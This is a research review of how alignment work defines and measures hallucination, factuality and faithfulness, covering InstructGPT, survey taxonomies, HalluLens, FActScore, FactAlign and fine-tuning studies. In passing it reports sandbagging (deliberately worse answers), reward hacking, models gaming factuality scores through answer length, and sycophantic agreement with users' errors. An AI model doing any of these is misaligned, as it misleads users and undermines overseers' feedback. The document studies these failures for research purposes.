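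"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) named honesty as a goal but did not try to measure it. That would have required comparing the model's output with its beliefs, which could not be inferred because the model was "a big black box". The paper measured truthfulness instead. It tested faithfulness by how often the model made up information in "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing, where the output should contain only what the input supports. It tested factual accuracy with TruthfulQA.

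The training was an early large-scale use of RLHF. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote example responses, and Ouyang and colleagues used these for supervised fine-tuning. For some 33,000 other prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model $r_\theta$ on these pairs by minimising

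$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ is the one ranked lower. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the labeler would prefer $y_w$. The loss falls as the reward model gives preferred responses higher scores.

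The labelers' preferences depended partly on their instructions, which changed during the project. While producing the training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from rankings in which a helpful answer with a false detail could be placed above a more accurate but less useful one. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks.

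InstructGPT still did better than GPT-3 on both measures. In closed-domain tasks it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, which customers had written for earlier versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

The TruthfulQA result is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the improvements "small but significant". If GPT-3's rate was near the 18 per cent in the table above, doubling it would still leave more than 60 per cent of answers false or uninformative. The smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the models were instructed to reply "I have no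 comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at holding back instead of confidently stating a falsehood.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows. A reward model trained on such rankings could learn to favour cautious wording even when caution is unwarranted, which would make a model sound better calibrated without improving its calibration. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, attributing some to experts, before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

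### Several goals under one word

By early 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were both treating invented content as an alignment failure and reporting reductions in it as progress. Factual accuracy and faithfulness were now both among the stated goals of alignment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept the HHH definition and reported that its methods improved honesty, though it described them as "just scratching the surface" of the problem. Some researchers later disputed whether reducing hallucination is alignment work at all.

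The vocabulary became less precise. Ouyang and colleagues defined truthfulness as whether a model's statements about the world are true, but one of their two measures of it was made-up content in closed-domain tasks. A true statement can fail that measure. If a summary silently corrects a source's wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, the new date is true but would count as made up. Neither result would show whether the model was honest in the narrower sense.

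The labelers' instructions for the final evaluations combined the goals in the same way. Under the single heading "truthful", labelers were to check for details that were not in the input, false claims about the world and misleading answers. An evaluator can separate these problems by recording each one, as the closed-domain measure did for made-up content, but a reward model trained only on overall rankings does not receive those separate labels.

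## 2023 to 2026: how surveys define hallucination and place it among alignment goals

By 2023, there was enough research on aligning language models for people to write surveys of it. The surveys published since then group this research under different headings, so they differ on whether a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower counts as a failure of alignment or only as a symptom of one. They also define "hallucination" differently, so two surveys can apply the word to different answers.

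### Where alignment surveys put false and unfaithful answers

*Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into outer alignment, inner alignment and interpretability. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system pursues that objective. The survey uses the HHH goals to define what people want and, like Askell and colleagues, treats accuracy as part of honesty.

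Faithfulness has no such place among their goals but appears in their chapter on evaluation, where they split factuality into two tests. Factual consistency, another name for faithfulness, measures whether an output agrees with the context the model was given. Factual precision measures whether each piece of information in the output is accurate. A true statement can therefore fail the consistency test, as it could fail InstructGPT's measure of truthfulness.

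Liu and colleagues' *Trustworthy LLMs*, also from 2023, lists seven requirements for a trustworthy model, including reliability, safety, fairness and robustness. Reliability covers misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Misinformation there mostly means wrong answers about the world, while hallucination means content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. This nearly gives faithfulness its own heading, but hallucination also includes claims that no source can verify.

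*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji and colleagues, names robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the goals for an AI system, and does not list accuracy as a goal of its own. It lists hallucination separately, among misaligned behaviours such as power-seeking and deception, as a kind of "untruthful output". Ji and colleagues worry more about models that selectively give wrong answers to less educated users. They also count it as deceptive when a model gives a worse answer than it could, because people then cannot give reliable feedback. The survey treats false statements as important mostly for what they reveal about the system or might lead to.

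*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) sorts alignment goals into three levels. A model at the first level follows instructions, at the second it responds in the way people prefer, and at the third it applies explicit principles about what is good. Accuracy appears at every level. At the first, following an instruction means producing a result that is correct in a narrow sense, though a model that has learned to do this may still hallucinate. At the second, the survey lists TruthfulQA among the tests for preferences. At the third, one of the sets of principles is HHH (helpful, honest, harmless), which includes accuracy under honesty.

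At the second level, accuracy counts only as far as the people comparing responses notice it and care about it, while at the third it is written down as an explicit value. Yao and colleagues favour explicit values partly because human choices are inconsistent and a model may learn the wrong pattern from a limited number of them.

Two surveys from 2025 start from training methods. One of them, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), covers methods that use reward scores to train or steer a model. It lists factuality, harmlessness and helpfulness as the three main objectives of preference alignment, which is the "helpful, honest and harmless" (HHH) list with factuality in place of honesty. Wu defines hallucination as fluent content that is factually incorrect or fabricated.

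Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, cover models that take images, video or audio as well as text. According to them, alignment methods for these models were first designed to reduce hallucination and only later used to improve safety, conversation and reasoning. They sort the tests for these methods into six areas, including hallucination.

| Survey | Top-level goals | Place of factuality | Place of faithfulness | Reason given |
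|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Under honesty | A test within factuality | False content damages trust and limits use in medicine and law |
| Ji and colleagues | Robustness, interpretability, controllability, ethicality | Not a goal; untruthful output is a misaligned behaviour | None | HHH stresses a narrow kind of safety |
| Yao and colleagues | Instructions, preferences, values | Spread over all three | None | Goals have moved from basic abilities towards values |
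| Liu and colleagues | Seven, including reliability | Misinformation, under reliability | Hallucination, under reliability | Outputs should be correct and consistent, with proper confidence |
| Wu | Factuality, harmlessness, helpfulness | One of the three | None of its own | Hallucination is pervasive, especially in tasks that need knowledge |
| Yu and colleagues | No fixed set; six areas of evaluation | Under hallucination | Also under hallucination | Alignment methods for these models began as a remedy for hallucination |

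### Why the classifications differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each survey defines alignment. Ji and colleagues emphasise objectives over capabilities, and they trace most failures to either reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues had described, a system exploits a flawed objective. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations.

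A model that learned 1899 from a faulty web page seems to have done neither, whereas one that gives that date because judges rewarded confident dates looks like a case of reward hacking. As with Kenton and colleagues' distinction between errors and deception, how the same sentence is classified can depend on its cause. A wrong date that comes from a simple gap in knowledge would also be an odd fit for robustness. Although robustness includes operating reliably in varied conditions, Ji and colleagues stress that it concerns the correctness of the system's objective as well as its capabilities.

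A survey that starts from desired behaviour avoids this difficulty. Users want correct dates, so a wrong date is a failure whatever caused it. *Trustworthy LLMs* treats reliability this way, and HHH treats honesty the same way.

Surveys with similar definitions of alignment can still list different goals, depending on where they look for the content of "human values". Shen and colleagues also define alignment by objectives, requiring that a system's outer and inner objectives both agree with human values. They still include accuracy, because they describe those values using HHH, which is largely a list of behaviours. In their introduction, they go further and say that alignment ensures accurate and coherent responses as well as safe and ethical ones.

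Yu and colleagues also use "alignment" to mean the training stage after supervised fine-tuning, which usually uses preference data. Under this definition, the goals of alignment are whatever developers have used that stage to improve. This is a good way to organise methods, but it helps little in deciding whether accuracy belongs to alignment in principle, since any ability that preference training improved would count as a goal.

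Wu treats factuality as an objective of preference alignment, but mathematical reasoning and code generation as separate applications of the same reward methods. A wrong date would therefore be an alignment failure, while GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 times 123 would presumably be a failure of mathematical reasoning. This division is largely a matter of custom, since both errors are false statements that a program can check against a reference answer.

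Wu does not explain why factuality replaces honesty, but an obvious reason to prefer it in a survey of rewards is that a reward needs something a person or program can score. Wu mentions human judgements about factuality and outside knowledge sources as the main bases for scoring, and neither shows what a model believes. A reward for factuality therefore penalises an honest mistake and gives credit for a true statement that the model represents as false.

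### Why faithfulness rarely has its own heading

None of the three 2025 works on alignment goals and methods discussed here, including the study of developers' documents below, treats faithfulness to an input as a main goal alongside factuality. Kaltenpoth and Müller's 2025 survey comes closest, since it lists unfaithful answers among alignment's main concerns.

One likely explanation is that people wrote these lists of goals with a general assistant in mind. Many questions to an assistant come without a document, so the answer has no source to be faithful to. HHH can also partly cover faithfulness, because misreporting a document means giving inaccurate information about its contents.

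But a heading affects what people test. If factuality means agreement with the world, a summary that silently corrects a document's 1899 to 1889 passes, although it hides the error. Tests for this sort of problem exist. Wu describes a benchmark for reward models used with retrieved documents, which includes detailed citation, suitable abstention and handling of conflicting information. Wu lists it under "other benchmarks", away from the discussion of factuality.

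In work on images, faithfulness to the input is central but is described as factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with facts, but many of the tests they list under it check whether the model describes what is in the picture, so the relevant facts are about the image. In one set of 1,400 corrected responses, 41.2 per cent of the hallucinations concerned objects, 20.3 per cent positions and 16.5 per cent numbers. Wu also classifies a method that trains on image captions under factuality.

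This usage causes little trouble with an ordinary photograph, because a faithful description of the photograph is usually also true of the scene. It works less well for a photograph of a sign that reads "Eiffel Tower, opened 1899", because a model that reads out the sign correctly is faithful to the image but repeats a false date.

### What developers say they are aiming for

Surveys classify other people's research, so their headings may not match the goals that companies pursue. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the goals that developers state in public papers, technical reports and model documentation. It covers six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, Chalkidis tried to answer ten questions, such as which objectives the developers chose, who chose them, and what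 happens when objectives conflict. He counted only clear statements of intent, not passing remarks that a model had improved in some respect.

All the developers based their idea of alignment on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Factual accuracy is therefore one of their stated goals, although *AI Alignment* does not include it among its four goals. The developers' three goals do not include faithfulness to an input. Chalkidis sees their list as a sign of stagnation because the field has not moved beyond the HHH framework of 2021.

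However, the name of the third goal has changed from honesty in HHH to truthfulness in Chalkidis's summary and factuality in Wu's survey.

Chalkidis also found that developers rarely say which goal takes priority when goals conflict, and often don't make clear who decided. Accuracy can conflict with helpfulness. A user who wants a definite date may find "I'm not sure" unhelpful, so someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for fewer false dates. InstructGPT's developers did describe the priorities they gave their labelers. Without such a description, outsiders cannot tell whether a model gives false answers because its developers failed to make it accurate or because they put another goal first.

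The finding that developers agree on three goals has limits. Chalkidis left out Mistral AI because its documents hardly discuss alignment, so the finding covers only developers who wrote about the subject. The latest documents he used are from August 2025. The goals companies state in public documents may also differ from what their training rewards.

He is also sceptical of the word "value", arguing that it often makes narrow requirements for a service sound like universal human values. This is a fair challenge to the top level of Yao and colleagues' scheme, because giving the right opening date for a monument may be a moral principle, but it is also what a customer expects from a product that answers questions.

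### Factuality and faithfulness as two types of hallucination

Surveys of hallucination also changed its definition in this period. The older split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors depended on the model having a source to report, and chatbots often have none. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues therefore proposed two broader types and divided each of them further.

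Factuality hallucination covers conflicts with the world and claims that nobody can confirm:

- **Factual contradiction.** The output conflicts with known facts. It may name the wrong thing, as in "The tower opened in 1899", or connect two real things wrongly, as in a claim that Gustave Eiffel painted the tower's portrait when he in fact built it.
- **Factual fabrication.** The output makes a claim that no evidence can establish. The extinct "Parisian tiger" belongs here. So do overclaims, which present a contested or subjective opinion as if everyone accepted it, such as "The tower is the most beautiful building in Europe".

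Faithfulness hallucination covers conflicts with what the user supplied or with the rest of the answer:

- **Instruction inconsistency.** The model does something other than what the user asked. It might answer a question that the user wanted translated.
- **Context inconsistency.** The output conflicts with material the user supplied, as when a summary of the faulty history gives 1889.
- **Logical inconsistency.** The answer conflicts with itself. A model might correctly work out that the tower opened 100 years before 1989 and then conclude that it opened in 1899.

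This definition of faithfulness covers more than agreement with an input. Its violations also include answering a question instead of translating it, which does not misreport a document, and arithmetic errors, which need not involve a document. A rate of "faithfulness hallucination" that included all three kinds of error could rise because a model had become worse at reasoning, even if its summaries had not changed.

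The split also makes it easy to confuse the test for an error with its cause. To check factuality, a judge compares the output with the world; to check faithfulness, the judge compares it with the user's material or the rest of the answer. Neither comparison identifies what went wrong inside the model. Huang and colleagues discuss causes separately, under data, training and the process of generating an answer, but a reader could easily assume that factuality errors come from missing knowledge and faithfulness errors from inattention to the input.

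The faulty history of Paris shows why that assumption fails. A model that copies 1899 into its summary makes a factual error because it follows the document closely. More knowledge might not prevent this, since the model may already have the right date in its weights. If the model writes 1889 instead, it makes a faithfulness error, probably because its knowledge is accurate.

The same cause can also have opposite effects on factual accuracy. A model that tends to rely on its weights over a document will correct the old error about the tower, but it may also replace the name of a newly elected mayor with that of the previous one. Both summaries are unfaithful, but only the first is true. A developer who knew only the two error rates could not tell that the same tendency had produced both errors.

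### HalluLens and errors that come from the training data

*HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines the second. An intrinsic hallucination still conflicts with the input, while an extrinsic hallucination is now content inconsistent with the training data.

Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality. A statement is factual if it is correct about the world, regardless of what the model learned. A model can therefore be wrong without hallucinating. For example, if its training data ended before an election, it may name the previous mayor, which is false but consistent with that data. The imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA seem to be further examples, though they would count as factuality hallucinations under Huang and colleagues' scheme.

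A good practical argument for the distinction is that a model that invents a date needs a different remedy from one that repeats a wrong date from a web page. Better data might help the second model. The first either had the right information and needed to recall it, or had none and needed to say that it lacked the answer. A definition based only on whether the answer is true groups these two errors together.

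This definition is hard to apply because most developers do not release their training data, so outsiders can seldom check what was in it. *HalluLens* works around this partly by using questions based on Wikipedia, which was probably in most models' training data. It also includes questions about things that do not exist, such as made-up animals and medicines, where the training data contains no answer and the correct response is to acknowledge that. These are reasonable substitutes for checking the training data, but Wikipedia is only a small part of that data. If another site in the data gave the wrong date and the model repeated it, the test would count the answer as a hallucination, though under the definition it might not be one.

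Even with full access, the definition is hard to apply when the training data conflict. A large body of web text probably contains both 1889 and 1899 as the tower's opening date. It is unclear whether an answer of 1899 is then consistent with the training data, or how many pages would have to give that date for it to count as consistent.

### The four Eiffel Tower answers under each definition

The four answers from the summarization example show how much these definitions differ. In the table, "source only" means comparing an output with its source, as in the 2022 survey of hallucination in text generation, and "facts only" means comparing it with facts about the world, as in Wu's survey.

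| Answer | Source only | Facts only | Huang and colleagues | *HalluLens* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tower opened in 1899" | No hallucination | Hallucination | Factuality | No hallucination |
| "The tower opened in 1889" | Intrinsic | No hallucination | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| "The tower opened in 1925" | Intrinsic | Hallucination | Both types | Intrinsic |
| "The document gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889" | No hallucination | No hallucination | Neither type | No hallucination |

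The answer "1925" counts as a hallucination under all the definitions. They differ on the two answers that match the document or the world but not both. The verdicts on the last answer hold only if the judge treats the correction as a comment on the document. A stricter judge, who tested every clause against the document, would mark "the tower opened in 1889" as a contradiction and penalise the most useful answer of the four.

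Source-only and facts-only tests each flag two of the four answers as containing a hallucination, a rate of 50 per cent, but they flag different pairs. A matching rate is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues' scheme flags three answers, or 75 per cent.

*HalluLens* agrees with the source-only rule here because every verdict depends only on the document. It differs when there is no document. Suppose a user asks when the tower opened, and one model was trained on pages that all give 1889 while another was trained on pages that all give 1899.

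| Answer | Facts only | *HalluLens*, training data gives 1889 | *HalluLens*, training data gives 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1899" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | No hallucination |
| "1889" | No hallucination | No hallucination | Extrinsic |
| "1925" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

In the last column, the true answer counts as the hallucination, because the model could only have reached it by departing from everything it had learned. This table omits the fourth answer because that answer would refer to a document the user never supplied.

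The choice of definition can also reverse a result. For example, a model might summarize 100 documents that each contain one wrong date. Before additional training, it copies the error in 80 summaries, silently corrects it in 12, gives a third date in 3 and points out the error in 5. Afterwards, it copies the error in 20 and silently corrects it in 72, and the other two counts stay the same.

| Rule | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after |
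|---|---|---|
| Source only | 15 | 75 |
| Facts only | 83 | 23 |
| Either type, as in Huang and colleagues | 95 | 95 |

Three researchers could all count correctly, yet one could report that the training had cut hallucination by almost three quarters, another that it had made hallucination five times as common, and a third that it had made no difference.

Most documents contain fewer errors than these, so real differences are usually smaller, but they can still be large. In Cao and colleagues' human-labelled set of BART news summaries, 32 per cent of the names, dates and similar items checked were hallucinations by the source-only rule. The rate falls to 17 per cent if true items are not counted as hallucinations. That 17 per cent still includes items the annotators could not confirm. *AI Alignment* would count these as hallucinations because they lack verifiability, but a rule limited to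 proven falsehoods would not.

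## 2023 to 2026: training language models to state facts correctly

From 2023, researchers found that ordinary alignment training can make a language model less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning can damage its recall of facts learned earlier, and preference optimization can favour answers that please a judge over correct ones. Other researchers used the same training methods to improve accuracy by rewarding statements that a reference source supports.

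### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may contain facts that the model never learned. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others suggested that this could teach a model to make things up. Suppose an example gives the opening date of an obscure village church. A model that hasn't learned the date is trained to state it anyway. After many such examples, it might answer every question confidently, whether or not it has learned the answer.

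In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They used short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", and gave the model no documents to consult.

To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 answers drawn at random from its predictions. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four categories:

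| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most likely answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some of the randomly drawn answers are right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on questions about other facts. The training examples did not contain the test answers, so extra errors meant the model had become worse at using knowledge it already had. They counted these errors as hallucinations, meaning false statements about the world.

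The damage appeared late in training. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference then. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything. When Unknown examples made up half of the training set, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the earlier point to 38.8 per cent. When they made up the whole set, it fell from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

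A simple formula fitted the results of these runs well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 percentage points, and learning all the Unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

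Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early or by removing unfamiliar facts from the examples. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 matched their SFT examples to facts the model had already learned. But training only on HighlyKnown questions, which cover the facts the model had learned best, gave 40.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.6 per cent for MaybeKnown ones, probably because the model got no practice at recalling facts it had learned less well.

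Another remedy was to replace the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy. It avoided many wrong answers, but it answered only about 36 per cent of all the questions correctly, down from 43.0 per cent.

### Whether the model learns to guess or forgets what it knew

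Gekhman and colleagues thought their results supported Schulman's suggestion. Their best evidence came from kinds of question they had left out of training. For example, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts about where places are could lower accuracy on questions about who founded an organisation, though the two share no facts. A general habit of answering without knowledge would explain the drop.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found similar damage in three other models. In their main run, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known reached 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. They explain the damage differently, arguing that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

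They tested this with invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model fully learned which country each place was in, for both kinds of name. If the damage came from a habit of asserting unknown facts, both kinds should have caused it. But after the model learned 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and only 2.1 with codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with realistic names and no more than 4 with codes. Names that mixed real pieces with code caused an intermediate drop.

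A simplified model of memory suggests why similarity matters. Suppose the network stores each subject $x$ as a vector $k_x$ and each answer $y$ as a vector $u_y$. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\; k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. Learning that a code is in Greece has little effect on where the model places Milan, because the factor is small for that pair.

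This is strong evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches models to guess. Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only with questions the model could originally answer, so their test could not show whether it had also begun to guess more often on questions it had never been able to answer. Fine-tuning could make a model forget which country Milan is in and also teach it to invent opening dates for churches.

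Teaching a model to say "I don't know" addresses guessing, but forgetting needs a different remedy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model if its predictions move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general SFT dataset, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the model's responses worse.

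### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A short question usually has one right answer, but a biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. To train a model to write accurate biographies, developers need a way to score the whole text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential method that splits a text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks every claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. The score, also known as factual precision, is the share of claims that the source supports.

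For example, a model might write: "Gustave Eiffel was a French engineer, born in Dijon in 1832. His company built the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899."

| Atomic claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel was French | Yes |
| He was an engineer | Yes |
| He was born in Dijon | Yes |
| He was born in 1832 | Yes |
| His company built the Eiffel Tower | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1899 | No |

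The source supports five of the six claims, so the text scores 5/6, or 83 per cent.

Every claim counts equally, so a wrong opening date lowers the score as much as a wrong nationality. A true claim counts as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it, just as true additions to news summaries counted as hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' study. The score measures whether the source supports the claims, which is good evidence of factual accuracy only if the source is reliable and covers the subject.

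Min and colleagues estimated that checking one text by hand costs about $4, so developers use automatic checkers for training. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) had GPT-3.5 split answers into claims, write search queries and check each claim against passages from Wikipedia. Their copy of Wikipedia dated from December 2021, so a correct claim about a later event would probably have failed this check.

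### Turning factuality scores into preferences

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used such scores in place of human preferences. They sampled several answers to the same prompt, scored each one, and paired them, treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. Three answers that scored 83, 67 and 50 per cent would give three pairs.

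They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -E\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

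Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss has the same form as the one for InstructGPT's reward model, but the change in an answer's log probability replaces the reward.

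At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training makes the accurate answer twice as likely as before and the inaccurate answer half as likely. The two logarithms then differ by $\log 4$, or 1.386, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626.

The formula would favour longer or friendlier answers just as readily, so the gain in accuracy depends entirely on how developers choose the pairs.

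Tian and colleagues' method reduced the share of incorrect claims by 58 per cent in biographies and 40 per cent in answers to medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat, a model of the same size trained with ordinary RLHF. They also tried a version that needed no reference source. It turned each claim into a question and measured how consistently the model answered it. This version would miss a myth that the model had learned well, such as the ones in TruthfulQA.

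In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues extended the approach from biographies and medical questions to general instructions, and changed SFT as well as preference optimization. They had found that a model became less factual when its SFT examples came from a version of it that could look things up. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this happened because the retrieved texts introduced new facts. For instructions that called for facts, FLAME therefore used the model's own answers as SFT examples. At the DPO stage, it combined pairs ranked by factuality with the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness. The resulting model was more factual than one with standard training and followed instructions about as well.

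A preference between two whole answers doesn't show which sentence was wrong. Huang and Chen addressed this with FactAlign, which labels each sentence as well as the whole answer. It builds on KTO, an alternative to DPO that trains on individual answers labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs. FactAlign labels a sentence good only if the source supports all its claims. In the biography of Eiffel, the first sentence would be good and the second bad, although the second also contains a true claim. In a comparison that used one round of training, adding the sentence labels raised factual precision from 73.3 to 78.4 per cent.

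Three rounds of FactAlign training, each using fresh answers from the improved model, raised precision in all the models that Huang and Chen tested, and also made the models' answers longer. The last column below is an estimate, the average number of claims multiplied by the average share that the source did not support.

| Model | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
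|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's answers became slightly more precise, but they contained almost twice as many unsupported claims. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so answers to ordinary prompts would contain fewer. Even so, a reader who trusts every sentence could pick up more errors from the model with the better score.

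### How a model can score well by saying less

FactAlign encouraged longer answers partly because a model scored only on factual precision could raise its score just by writing less. The biography of Eiffel would score 100 per cent if it left out the tower's opening date, and so would the single sentence "Gustave Eiffel was French".

Wei, Yang and colleagues, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), proposed a score called F1@K to prevent this. It assumes that a user wants $K$ supported claims, and it combines precision $P$ with recall $R_K$, which measures how close the answer comes to that number:

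$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{supported claims}}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

(The formula printed in the FactAlign paper counts all claims towards $K$, but its published scores fit the version above.) With $K = 100$, three made-up answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 claims, 48 supported | 96% | 48% | 64% |
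| 100 claims, 75 supported | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The one-claim answer no longer scores well, but the answer with 25 unsupported claims now scores higher than the shorter one with two. If $K$ were 50, that shorter answer would score higher, at 96 per cent to 86, so the choice of $K$ determines how many errors a developer will accept in return for more detail. FactAlign labelled an answer as good if its F1@100 was above 75 per cent, which helps to explain why Gemma's answers doubled in length while their precision hardly changed.

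The problem gets worse in online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers and training reinforces whatever scores well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), found that models given a FActScore-style reward began writing less detailed or less relevant answers. Counting claims wouldn't fully solve this, because a model could add true statements about an easier subject. Their reward therefore combined precision with separate scores for detail and relevance. Across six tests of long answers, training with this reward reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased detail by 23 per cent, and the answers were as helpful as before.

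### Judges who prefer agreement and confidence

These methods reward accuracy directly, whereas training on ordinary preference data rewards the responses that judges prefer, and judges often prefer responses that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one.

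Training on such choices can cause factual errors that don't come from missing knowledge. A model might correctly answer 1889 when asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, but agree with a user who says they think it was 1899.

Agreement is not always sycophantic, since users are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must make the response less reliable, for example by omitting a needed correction. By this definition, a model can comfort an upset user without being sycophantic if it still gives the right date. But it would be sycophantic to praise the user's knowledge of Paris and never mention the mistake, even if every claim in the answer were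 true and it therefore got a perfect FActScore.

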